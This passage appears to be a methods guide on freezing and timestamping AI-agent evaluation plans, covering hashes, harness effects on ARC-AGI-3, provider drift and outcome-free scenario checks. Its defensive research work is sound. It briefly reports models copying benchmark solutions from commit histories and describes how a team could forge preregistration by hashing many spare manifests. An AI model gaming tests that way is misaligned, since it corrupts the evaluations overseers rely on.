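SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the refund policy gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The team lists each file's hash in the manifest, then hashes the manifest itself. Someone who edits the grader could also update its hash in the manifest so that the two match, but this would change the manifest's hash. The team therefore only needs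 to deposit this one hash with an outsider as proof of the manifest's date.

The runner, the program that starts the episodes, recomputes the hashes from the live files and stops if any differs from the manifest. Kadu and colleagues' runner does this for 29 file paths before every episode. A single check at the start would miss an edit made halfway through the 80 refund episodes. The runner's own code belongs in the manifest too, since anyone who can edit the runner can delete the check.

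Readers can repeat the comparison after the study. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which describes a tool layer for agents that design genome edits, comes with a script that re-hashes its analysis-plan files. Of 120 locked files, 116 match their recorded hashes, and the other four belong to an early lock that a later one replaced. A table also links ten of the paper's claims, including one with a null result, to the hash of the plan that fixed each claim.

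A hash check can pass without being able to detect a change. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes a plan that required 240 prepared files to match the manifest and assigned the check to two programs. One ran before the files existed. The other read archived copies and computed the "expected" hash from the same text it was checking, so the two hashes could never differ. The files were only really checked in the step that prepared them. A team can guard against ineffective checks by altering one character in a copy of the grader and confirming that the runner does not start.

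### Why the harness belongs in the manifest

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the same two OpenAI features as the company's July harness, retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations. The headline scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, but they came from different levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars, were:

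| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
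| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At equal effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. It also changes how much the other settings matter. Reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter, so a manifest that fixed the effort but not the harness would leave open the setting with the larger effect. The effect of a cost budget also depends on the harness. A limit of $20,000 would have let four of the six Provider Adapter runs finish and none of the Standard ones.

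People lost track of which harness produced which score almost at once. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous gain. OpenAI's draft announcement for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the live version gave 99.99%. Since 98.6% is the Provider Adapter's score at maximum effort, the company may simply have switched to the best-scoring row.

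Small differences in settings can produce such gaps. In its July post on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI notes that the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, while its own version set the limit at 175,000 tokens. The company considers the two limits similar for these games because most of the text is grids in which each character is one token. In ordinary English a token is several characters long, so the same substitution would let the model keep far more text. A manifest entry that said only "limit: 175,000" would not show which unit was used.

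The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare providers, while OpenAI wants tests to match the way it deploys its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, who rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every API customer can use, if the developer reports the settings and the cost. Freezing the harness in the manifest can stop a team from choosing one after seeing which scores higher, though it can't settle which harness is right.

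### What nobody can hash

A team that uses a model hosted on a provider's computers can hash its request but not the model, and the provider may change the model while keeping the name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers written six months apart may both report results for "gpt-4o" but have tested different models. Part of the harness can also be hidden from the team. With the Provider Adapter, for example, ARC Prize could not see the preserved reasoning that passed between requests.

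The first remedy is to choose a dated snapshot, which the provider promises not to change, over a general name that always points to the newest version. But the team depends on the provider to keep that promise, and Vaccaro warns that behaviour may change even under a fixed version identifier. The second is to log the date of every request and any version identifier returned with the reply, and to archive the complete inputs and outputs. The team can then detect any change that the provider labels, but it may miss an unlabelled one, and it can't rerun the old model to find out what difference the change made.

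Interleaving the conditions protects the comparison even if nobody notices a provider update. Suppose the reminder has no effect, and the refund team runs all 40 plain episodes in the morning and all 40 with the reminder in the afternoon. A provider update at noon raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 80%. In each scenario, the chance that only the reminder run succeeds is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the chance that only the plain run succeeds is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The expected split is 16 to 4 (p ≈ 0.012), so the reminder would wrongly appear to help.

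If the two episodes of each scenario run back to back, both normally use the same version of the model, and each discordant pair is again a fair coin toss if the reminder has no effect. At most one pair straddles the update, and the random order within pairs makes that one fair too. But if the update arrives halfway through, both conditions average about 65% success, which describes neither the old model nor the new one. And if the reminder helped only the old version, the study would report a diluted effect that customers wouldn't see with either version.

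Live websites raise the same difficulty. A shop can change its prices or return policy between two episodes, and the team cannot freeze someone else's server. It can save a copy of the site and test on that, as the refund study does with its simulated shop, but then it learns nothing about how the agent copes when the real site changes. Kadu and colleagues partly solve this by scripting the change. The clinic session moves to a new location during the task, but they fix the new location, the event that triggers the move and a guard against its happening twice beforehand.

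When the grader is a hosted model, drift can alter the scores of episodes that haven't changed. Vaccaro asks for the grading prompt, the grader's version, and a procedure for cases where graders disagree or refuse to answer. A team can also have the grader mark the same small set of old transcripts at the start and end of scoring. Different marks would suggest drift but not prove it, because a model may mark the same transcript differently twice in a row. An open-weight grader avoids the problem because the team can hash and keep its weights, but the best available grader may not be open-weight.

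### What two templates ask for

Vaccaro's template closely resembles the refund manifest. Besides the models, prompts and settings, it covers token, time and retry limits, the primary outcome, the statistical test, and the treatment of refused or malformed replies. Researchers who plan to test several models or prompts must list all of them and report every result. They must also disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried during piloting, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A manifest can't supply that history, because it lists only the version the team kept.

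*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, publicly or privately, and file a final report at the end of the sixth that explains every deviation. The protocol requires more detail than Vaccaro's about the purpose of an evaluation. Evaluators have to state why they are running it, what would count as success, and why they chose their methods over the alternatives. The protocol is less specific than Vaccaro's about the software. Carro and colleagues designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they advise against it for very short projects, purely exploratory work and well-established routine tests.

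The two differ most in how they treat early data. Vaccaro wants pilots disclosed at registration and any later adjustment to follow a rule written in advance. PREP-Eval schedules pilots after registration and lets evaluators change the protocol if they find problems. Its analysis phase begins with a look through the full data, after which evaluators may adjust the analysis plan. They must document each change, but an analysis adjusted after they have seen the data is no longer confirmatory. A team could combine the two by using PREP-Eval to plan the project and then freezing a manifest after the last pilot, just before the real run.

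### What benchmark papers leave out

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had meanwhile received a new version tag. They then rated twelve well-known benchmark papers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully each paper disclosed each of five items: the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure.

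The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and four papers on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified its container image by digest. Most described the harness and tools in some form, but run dates, seeds and limits on output were usually missing. The auditors found omissions but no false statements.

A single auditor ran this pilot and scored two of the agent papers from an abstract and a repository page because the full text failed to load. The write-up's text gives all eight agent papers 0.5 for identity, but its table gives AgentBench 1.0, which fits the reported average of 0.56. The sample consists of papers that introduced benchmarks, and the auditor expects more recent papers reporting results on those benchmarks to score higher on the harness. The finding about digests is the most reliable because the auditor only had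 to check whether a digest was present.

Because the gaps were omissions, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose having the harness write the missing details to a file at the end of each run, and provide patches of about 30 lines that do this for two open-source agents. That file records what happened, including token counts and failures, which nobody can know in advance, whereas a frozen manifest must state the limits and rules before the run. Their format has no field for a hypothesis, a significance threshold or an exclusion rule, so a paper could get a full score for disclosure even if its authors chose all three after seeing the results.

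## How can an outsider tell that the manifest came first?

The invented refund manifest includes the line "frozen: 2026-10-05 09:00 UTC", but the team typed that line and could have done so after the run. The manifest's hash doesn't prove the date either. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of how models cope with long tasks, points out that a hash proves a document hasn't changed since someone hashed it, but not when that was. An outsider needs a date from someone other than the team, and some reason to believe that the run came later.

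### What a hash commits the team to

Cryptographers call a hash published ahead of its file a commitment. It is *binding* because the team can't later produce a different file with the same hash, and *hiding* because readers can't recover the file from the hash. The refund team can therefore publish the manifest's hash on 5 October, keep the forty scenarios secret so they don't end up in a model's training data, and release them a year later. Anyone can then hash the released files and check for a match.

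A hash does not hide a file's contents if the file is short or easy to guess. Suppose the team commits separately to the correct decision in each scenario, and each file contains only "refund" or "refuse". Anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Putting all forty answers into one file gives 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, but a graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in 18 minutes.

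The remedy is a *salt*, a long random string that the team adds to the file before hashing and later reveals with the file. With a 256-bit salt, someone who knows that the answer is one of two words would still have up to 2²⁵⁶ salts to try for each word. The salt needs a fixed length, or the team could later claim that the file begins at a different point. If the team wants to release some scenarios and keep the rest secret, each scenario also needs its own salt.

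*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tests whether Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims. In two of its three studies, the researchers fixed private commitments to their random seeds before contacting the model and revealed the seeds afterwards. They could then use the seeds to rebuild the specification of each run and check every recorded request against it.

### Who vouches for the date

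Many studies have only their own records. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 16 planning documents, but states that the times come from the local computer and that depositing the documents now can't prove when they were written. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) keeps its hashes and times in the project's own repository and describes them as local records. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had dated or hash-locked protocols for their original tests of a model that judges a robot's work, but used no external registry.

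The date on a version-control commit is little better as evidence than a file date, because it comes from the author's machine. Pushing the commit to a public host before the run helps if the host keeps its own record of when the push arrived.

Even an accurate timestamp may not show that a design was fixed before any results were seen. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, three early runs suggested the criterion used in the first phase. The author committed it at 17:40 on 12 August 2026, before running the other 17 seeds, but formally sealed it at 21:47, after looking at the results table. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of code retrieval, reports that its researchers committed one design on the day they first unblinded the main result. Only run logs show which came first, so they call those comparisons "design-committed" and not preregistered. They later preregistered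 a replication, but they don't claim that this improves the status of the original estimate.

RFC 3161 is an internet standard for signed timestamps. The team sends the manifest's hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them as a token. The authority never sees the manifest. Using two authorities protects the team if one has a wrong clock or a stolen key. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, used two on 8 September 2026 for a study of how to train tool-using agents, and published both tokens with the commands for checking them. Thirteen of the fourteen training runs started after that freeze. The other was a finished pilot, and Sakib already knew its learning curve when setting the threshold for a secondary endpoint. Sakib disclosed this in the frozen document. The tokens can't show what happened after the freeze, and Sakib acknowledges that some later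 changes were not recorded in the deviation log when they were made.

OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain instead of an authority. Public servers called calendars collect hashes from many users, hash them together in pairs until one remains, and put that one in a Bitcoin transaction. The proof is the list of neighbouring hashes that connects the manifest to the transaction. To back-date the manifest, a forger would have to redo the computation behind the block containing that transaction and every later block. The timestamp is approximate, because blocks arrive about every ten minutes on average and the time written on a block can be off by an hour or more.

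OSF and AsPredicted are websites that store research plans and date them. Because the site holds the plan itself, the team can't lose or withhold the file that explains the hash. OSF freezes formal registrations, but the owner of an ordinary OSF project can still replace or delete its files. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026), a study of a society of language-model agents, relied on the agents' own platform, where the judging criterion appeared 3.4 days before the data that would decide the prediction. The platform offers no way to edit an entry, but readers still have to trust whoever runs its database. The paper does not claim that the criterion was preregistered in the strong sense, because its definitions were developed after part of the data had come in.

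| Evidence | Whom the reader must trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local file date | The team, which can reset it | *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* |
| Commit in the team's own repository | The team, which can set commit dates and rewrite the history | *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* |
| Commit on a public host | The host, if it recorded the push; otherwise the team | *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* |
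| RFC 3161 token | The authority's clock and signing key | Sakib |
| OpenTimestamps proof | The Bitcoin network, for an approximate time | *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, first three runs |
| Deposit at OSF or AsPredicted | The website | *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, later experiments |

A team that registers a study externally still has to follow the rest of its plan. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered the last of four studies at OSF but did not commit one set of hashes before the first replication call. They recorded the lapse and reported all of that study's results as descriptive.

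### One study's record, minute by minute

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, a study of agents with out-of-date memories, has an unusually detailed chronology. On 25 August 2026 the author ran a 48-episode pilot and 58 seconds later had a manifest of 23 files. The author sent the manifest's hash to the OpenTimestamps calendars at 23:05:06 UTC. The runner would not start without a registration record, which followed at 23:06:19, and the first real episode was on disk at 23:06:42. The author committed the analysis of each run before starting the next, but deposited the package at OSF only after all three runs had finished.

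Although the deposit was late, anyone can still hash the 23 deposited files, confirm that they match the manifest, and follow the proof to Bitcoin blocks 964062 and 964064. But Bitcoin timestamps can't establish the order of events 96 seconds apart. The proof reached the blockchain some time after the submission, quite possibly after the first episode, so readers depend on the study's own clock for the start of the first run. The author calls the deposit an archival record, not a preregistration.

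A separate question is whether the pilot's results shaped the plan. Fifty-eight seconds left little time to study them, and the author reports that only one sentence of documentation changed between the pilot and the manifest. The pilot episodes are in the public archive, where readers can compare their prompts with the frozen ones.

For a corrected rerun and four further experiments, the author deposited the package first, downloaded it again and checked that every byte matched. OSF's dates for the four experiments were:

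| Experiment | OSF deposit (UTC) | First confirmatory model call | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 August, 21:54:49 | 22:19:33 | 24 min 44 s |
| B | 26 August, 21:54:50 | 22:57:13 | 62 min 23 s |
| X | 27 August, 17:01:25 | 17:02:01 | 36 s |
| C | 28 August, 02:31:28 | 02:33:31 | 2 min 3 s |

The word "confirmatory" matters because the author made 138 development calls before the freeze of Experiment X, to find out which models and providers could return valid answers. The author disclosed these calls, and none included the record that withdraws the outdated memory. In Experiment C, the author stopped a first launch before any episode was saved. That launch had begun about two minutes before the one in the table, and so within seconds of the deposit.

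The records put the manifest's deposit 36 seconds before the first call, but only the deposit time comes from OSF. The time of the first call comes from the author's own records, and the runner's registration check reads local files without contacting OSF. If outsiders had recorded both times, a lead of 36 seconds would be as convincing as a lead of a week.

### What a perfect timestamp leaves unproved

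A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain moment, but not what the team had already done. The refund team could run the study on Sunday, see which scenarios had worse results with the reminder, leave four of them out of a manifest timestamped on Monday, and change the dates in Sunday's logs. If the team reran the frozen study instead of changing the dates, the part of Sunday's result that was due to chance would not carry over. But the team would still gain from leaving out any scenario in which the reminder really does harm.

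*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* reports a search of the research team's logs for work done before the first planning document. Of the 1,504 model sessions from that period, only two mentioned either of the study's two benchmarks, and both were reviews of an unrelated manuscript. The first session to pose a relevant claim began nine minutes after the document. The search makes an earlier trial less likely, but a team that wanted to hide one could have deleted its log or used another computer.

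A team can also freeze several plans and show only one. In the earlier example, dropping four of the five unfavourable scenarios lowered p from 0.42 to 0.021. The team can't know before the run which four to drop, but there are only 91,390 ways to omit four of the forty scenarios. A short script can write a manifest for each, hash them all and combine the hashes under a single timestamp. After running all forty scenarios, the team publishes a 36-scenario manifest that omits four of the unfavourable five and reports a p-value of 0.021. This manifest did predate the run, but outsiders can't see the other 91,389 because unpublished manifests are kept secret to protect the scenarios.

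A public list of every registration would expose any spare plans a team had registered, as trial registries are meant to expose unpublished trials. The list has to include plans that teams would rather not disclose. OSF lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years and then makes it public, while AsPredicted keeps a plan private until an author releases it. Readers also need to be able to tell who filed each entry, because a team could register its spare plans under other names.

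### Tying the run to the manifest

PRML, which its developer describes on the funding site Manifund, is an open-source attempt to standardise proofs of this kind. Before a run, the evaluator fills in nine fields in a file. The file has a fixed layout so that versions of the software in four programming languages produce identical bytes. PRML hashes the file, obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and can also enter the hash in Rekor, a public transparency log. Anyone can later check the receipt offline, and the check returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

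The developer claims only that PRML proves the pass mark came first, and acknowledges on the same page that it currently proves slightly less. PRML can show that a manifest existed at a point in time, but it has no standard way to connect the manifest with evidence from the run. The developer calls the missing piece *execution linkage* and assigns it $13,000 of a $30,000 plan, more than any other item.

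A team can link a run to its manifest by putting the manifest's hash in the run's records. Nobody can predict the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet, so a record that contains the hash must be newer than the manifest. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) does something similar by naming the software revision in its logs. It argues that forging the order would require fabricating hours of runs and millions of tokens, but a dishonest team could instead take real logs from an earlier run and replace the dates and revision names.

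Such edits would contradict the model provider's records, which the team doesn't control. A provider could confirm when an account sent its first refund scenario and how many requests followed. A team that ran 80 episodes but reported only the 72 from a 36-scenario manifest would have to explain the other eight. For Experiments A and B, the stale-memory study stored a request identifier for every call, which a provider could look up. The check fails if the team used a second account or ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

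A model's release date can also show that the plan came before the run. If the refund manifest had specified the first model the provider released after 5 October, the team could not have tried that model beforehand without early access. Xu and Chen report that Thomas and colleagues (2026) confirmed their findings on the first eligible model released after their plan. Xu and Chen call this a stronger standard than their own.

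The refund team could also have an outsider hold the scenarios. The outsider publishes the scenarios' hashes, waits until the team has deposited the rest of the manifest, and only then releases the files. The team can't have run those scenarios earlier, but it can still run them five times afterwards and report only one run. To prevent that, the outsider has to run the agent as well, which requires the harness, access to the model and a budget. Readers then have to trust the outsider not to leak the scenarios or favour the team.

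Demand for such proof is still low. PRML's developer read 29 case studies from Singapore's AI assurance sandbox and could work out the rule for passing in only three, though the developer is raising money for a timestamping tool and so has an interest in that finding. According to the developer, an assurance firm objected that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The objection is reasonable where the client trusts the firm and the firm runs the tests itself. Readers of a laboratory's report on its own agent have no such firm to rely on, because the same people wrote the criteria, ran the tests and kept the logs.

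## How can scenarios be checked without seeing outcomes?

A timestamped manifest records scenarios without checking that they work. Suppose that in one of the forty invented refund scenarios somebody mistyped the order number, so the look-up tool finds nothing, and in another the grader expects a refund of $59.99 for headphones that cost $60. No agent can pass either scenario. If the team freezes the set unchecked, it will find these faults in the results, when any repair will look like an attempt to explain away failures. The team could find them earlier by running the agent and reading its failures, but then it would know how the agent does on scenarios that are supposed to be held out.

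The way out is to look for faults with something other than the tested agent's successes and failures.

### Why hiding the outcome works

The idea has a history in observational studies, where researchers can't assign the treatment. A researcher comparing the medical bills of smokers and non-smokers can match people on age, income and health in hundreds of ways. The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the researcher should finish the matching before looking at any bills. In a randomised trial the design is complete before the outcomes exist, and Rubin wanted observational studies to be designed with the same separation.

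Statisticians use a weaker version of this safeguard when they review a clinical trial's sample size partway through. They see outcomes but not the difference between the groups. The number of patients a trial needs depends on how much the outcome varies between patients, which is hard to predict. The statisticians therefore estimate the variation from all patients pooled together, without learning who received the drug, and recruit more patients if it is larger than expected. This hardly changes the false-positive rate.

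The same reasoning applies to the refund study's sign test, in which each discordant pair is a fair coin toss if the reminder does nothing. Removing every scenario that both runs failed, on the theory that it must be impossible, leaves every discordant pair in place, so the tosses stay fair. They also stay fair under any rule that would remove the same scenarios if the labels "reminder" and "plain" were swapped.

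Suppose someone removes every scenario that the agent passed in the plain version, because those seem too easy. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without the reminder, about twelve of the forty scenarios remain. The agent failed all of these in the plain version, so no result can be worse with the reminder, and about eight will be better by chance. Eight improvements and no declines give p = 0.008, even though the reminder has no effect.

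A symmetrical rule for dropping scenarios can still exaggerate a real difference. If the reminder wins eight of forty paired scenarios, loses two and ties thirty, the gain is six in forty, or 15 percentage points. If the team then drops twenty of the ties, the p-value stays at 0.109, but the gain rises to six in twenty, or 30 points.

### Checks that need only a script

Kadu and colleagues, whose simulated office software changes during a task, call this stage certification. Scripts run through each scenario before any model does. Every check ends in a pass, a violation or an error. An error means the check itself did not work, and it blocks the scenario just as a violation does, because otherwise a check that crashed could be counted as having found no violation.

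The first script is the reference policy, which issues the correct refund. If the grader rejects that refund, either the scenario or the grader is broken. The team has to run the script on all forty scenarios, not just a typical one, because a single wrong date can make a refund impossible. Before one of their earlier clinic experiments, Kadu and colleagues ran 44 scripted episodes on the exact scenarios they would use, and all 44 ended as expected.

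The next scripts are deliberately bad. One does nothing and should fail. Another approves every request. If 28 of the forty customers are entitled to their money, this script scores 70%, the same as the agent in the earlier examples. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well one model manages another model's coding work, used the do-nothing test along with a reference check. It kept a slice of a coding task only if the starting files failed at least one of the slice's new requirements and the finished files supplied with the task passed all of them.

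A more sophisticated bad script can expose a flaw in the whole design. In Kadu and colleagues' insurance task, the agent approves a claim for the sum claimed minus the deductible or the policy's current limit, whichever is smaller. The limit changes during the task, and in one condition a panel shows the new limit just before approval. The researchers wrote a script that enters the last limit it saw without working out which amount is smaller. It failed all ten scenarios without the panel and passed seven with it, a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0156) for a script that can't do the task.

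The script failed the other three scenarios because the limit had risen above the amount due. In one, the limit rose from 1,550 to 3,050, and the script approved 3,050 when only 2,694.51 was due after the deductible. The frozen plan therefore required a model to pass at least two of those three scenarios before the researchers would claim that it had done more than copy a number.

Any planned event in a scenario needs its own check. In the clinic task, the software must first show the agent a session's old location, then move the session on the agent's next booking request, only once and without affecting any other record. If the session moves too early, the agent never sees the old location and can't be misled by it. In control scenarios, an unrelated session moves at the same point, which shows whether the mechanism for moving sessions disturbs the agent even when the right answer stays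 the same.

To check a grader, a team can damage the record of a successful reference run, for example by changing a $60 refund to $6, posting it to another customer, or entering it twice. The grader should reject each damaged record but accept the original and harmless variations, such as different capitalization in the closing note. Graders can also fail an agent over format alone. In one insurance episode, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount but failed because it put some prose before the result on its final line. That failure is defensible, since the instructions asked for exactly one line in a fixed form, but a team should decide how to grade such cases before they occur.

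Isolation means the agent can't reach the answers. Kadu and colleagues planted marker files among the evaluator's data. They tried to read the files 15 times through the operating system, 8 times through the browser and 5 times by asking the model to fetch them, and every attempt failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

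The action budget is harder to check with a script, because the script is written with the solution already known. The reference script for a refund might need six of the thirty allowed steps, while an agent that reads every page of the refund policy needs twenty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed five of the ten insurance scenarios in which it had the panel, and in all five it used up its 40 actions without approving anything. Scripts had completed the same scenarios within the limit. A team can estimate the necessary budget better by running a different model, or by running the tested model on practice scenarios.

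These checks help only if a failed check can stop the study. Kadu and colleagues also planned a version of the insurance task in which the agent would see only screenshots and click on coordinates. In 18 of 144 checks the page did not fit in the window, and 4 of 404 values were illegible. They stopped the experiment before running any model, so it provides no evidence about agents. Without the checks, they might have recorded some failures that had more to do with window size than with the agent.

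### Faults that these checks miss

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has both a do-nothing check and a reference check, since some of its tests must fail on the unrepaired code and pass after a correct fix. Three experts also reviewed every candidate task. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that its engineers audited. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required particular details of the solution, and 18.8% had tests for features that the task description didn't mention.

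One task asks for type hints to appear in a diagram. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another task, the original fix dealt with three problems and the tests cover all of them, but the description mentions only one.

The original fix passes such tests because the programmers wrote the tests to validate that fix. The refund study could have the same fault. Suppose a customer paid $50 by card and $10 by gift voucher. The scenario's author writes a reference policy that refunds $60 to the card and a grader that checks for $60 on the card. An agent that correctly refunds $50 to the card and $10 to the voucher would fail, and running the reference policy would not reveal the error because the grader contains the same mistake. Running a second reference policy might reveal it if a colleague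 wrote that policy after reading only the customer's message and the shop's refund rules.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tasks had tests that covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review found it in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

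Both audits used models' attempts, which the refund team can't use without seeing outcomes. This method is also biased. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, and the audit would have missed any tests there that accept wrong answers. Repairing only the tasks a model fails also raises its score. A model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks, but none of the 82 faulty ones, would go from 80% to 96% if someone deleted those 82.

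A model's success doesn't prove that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that this parameter had probably been added in a particular release of the software, which evidently came from its training data. A team that treated the tested model's success as evidence of a sound scenario would have kept that task.

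Language models can also check scenarios for faults without attempting them. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings, and asked whether these were consistent with one another. This method found twelve faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. The benchmark's authors confirmed all twelve. In one task, the instruction specified a certain file but the reference solution read a different one. In another, the instruction required molecules in chemical notation but the grader checked for drug names. An audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models cost less than $15.

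Tu and colleagues also measured what auditors gain from seeing an agent's work. Claude Opus 4.6 found ten of the twelve faults from the task files alone, and eleven when it also had an agent's program and grading log. On a second benchmark, the extra material had mixed effects. Most of what the auditors found was therefore visible without any outcomes, but this same method had identified the twelve faults in the first place, and nobody knows how many others it missed. The second benchmark is a better test because experts had independently revised some of its tasks. Five models together matched 83.3% of the 24 problems that the experts had corrected.

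### How much may the team see?

A team can learn about its scenarios from several sources, which the table ranks by how much they reveal about the result.

| Source | What the refund team might learn | Outcome-free? |
|---|---|---|
| No model call | The reference policy can issue the refund | Yes |
| Another model | A message is ambiguous; a typical run takes twenty steps | Yes, for the tested agent |
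| The tested model, with outcomes masked | Its replies arrive and the harness can read them | Yes, if nothing visible gives the result away |
| Pooled outcomes | 64 of the 80 episodes succeeded, in unknown conditions | No, though it can't create a false difference |
| Full outcomes | The reminder won eight pairs and lost two | No |

The second source can shape a study without directly revealing anything about the tested agent. Wang and colleagues built 160 multiple-choice questions about what a coding agent should do next. They fixed four options for each question, ran all four to see which worked best, and kept only questions on which the same option won in two series of runs. The outcomes came from the coding agent, not the models that would later answer the questions, so the selection revealed none of those models' answers. But the questions over-represent decisions with one clearly best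 answer, so a model's score on them probably doesn't match the share of ordinary decisions it would get right.

Reports of technical problems can reveal masked outcomes. Under the refund manifest, an unreadable reply or a used-up budget counts as a failure, so an engineer who reports that six of the eighty episodes ran out of steps has told the team about six failures. During these checks, the team should therefore run the tested model only on practice scenarios that never enter the study, or not run it at all. Before Kadu and colleagues froze their Gemini experiment, they sent the model only synthetic images and tested the complete software against a stand-in server. That test stopped at episode 41 of 48 because a safeguard against leaking the access key mistook part of a screenshot for the key. It would have made the same mistake with 3 of 915 archived screenshots. They repaired the safeguard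 and repeated every admission check from the beginning, before Gemini had seen any claims.

A check is no longer outcome-free once anyone who can still change the scenarios learns something about the tested agent's success on them. Even a success rate pooled across conditions reveals too much. If the team knows from development that the plain version succeeds about 70% of the time, and learns that the two conditions together had an 80% success rate, it can work out that the reminder version's rate is about 90%.

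The most tempting way to leak outcomes is to screen scenarios for difficulty. A scenario that the agent always passes or always fails doesn't help measure the reminder's effect, so a team may run the plain version first and keep only the scenarios in between. If that run also counts in the study, the result can be as wrong as the eight-to-nil split above. If the team runs both conditions afresh, the comparison is fair but applies only to refund requests that are moderately hard for this particular model. The gain will probably be smaller for the shop's customers, whose requests aren't screened for difficulty.

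Screening distorts comparisons between models even more. Suppose two agents each handle 28 of the 40 scenarios reliably, but not the same 28. If a team removes every scenario the first agent can handle, that agent will score zero on the remaining 12. The second agent will score about 70% on them if its strengths are unrelated to the first's, even though the two agents are equally good across all 40.

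Researchers can estimate difficulty without the tested agent's outcomes, using the number of policy pages that apply, the time a person needs, or the results of a model outside the study. They can also keep every scenario and decide in advance what they will conclude if the agent passes nearly all of them. For the insurance task, Kadu and colleagues set a rule that they would consider whether the panel helps only if the agent failed at least five of the ten scenarios without it. Claude Opus 5 passed all ten, so they reported the successes and made no claim about the panel's effect on Opus.

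### What the certified scenarios showed

The clinic experiment used sixteen fresh scenarios, each under three conditions. The session moved in all of them. At the confirmation step, the agent saw either nothing extra, a reminder to check and a link to the session record, or the same reminder and link plus the new location. The insurance experiments had two conditions, with and without the panel.

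| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown | Discordant pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0/16 | 2/16 | 15/16 | 13 to 0 (value against reminder) | 0.0002 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10/10 | not tested | 10/10 | none | 1 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1/10 | not tested | 9/10 | 8 to 0 | 0.008 |
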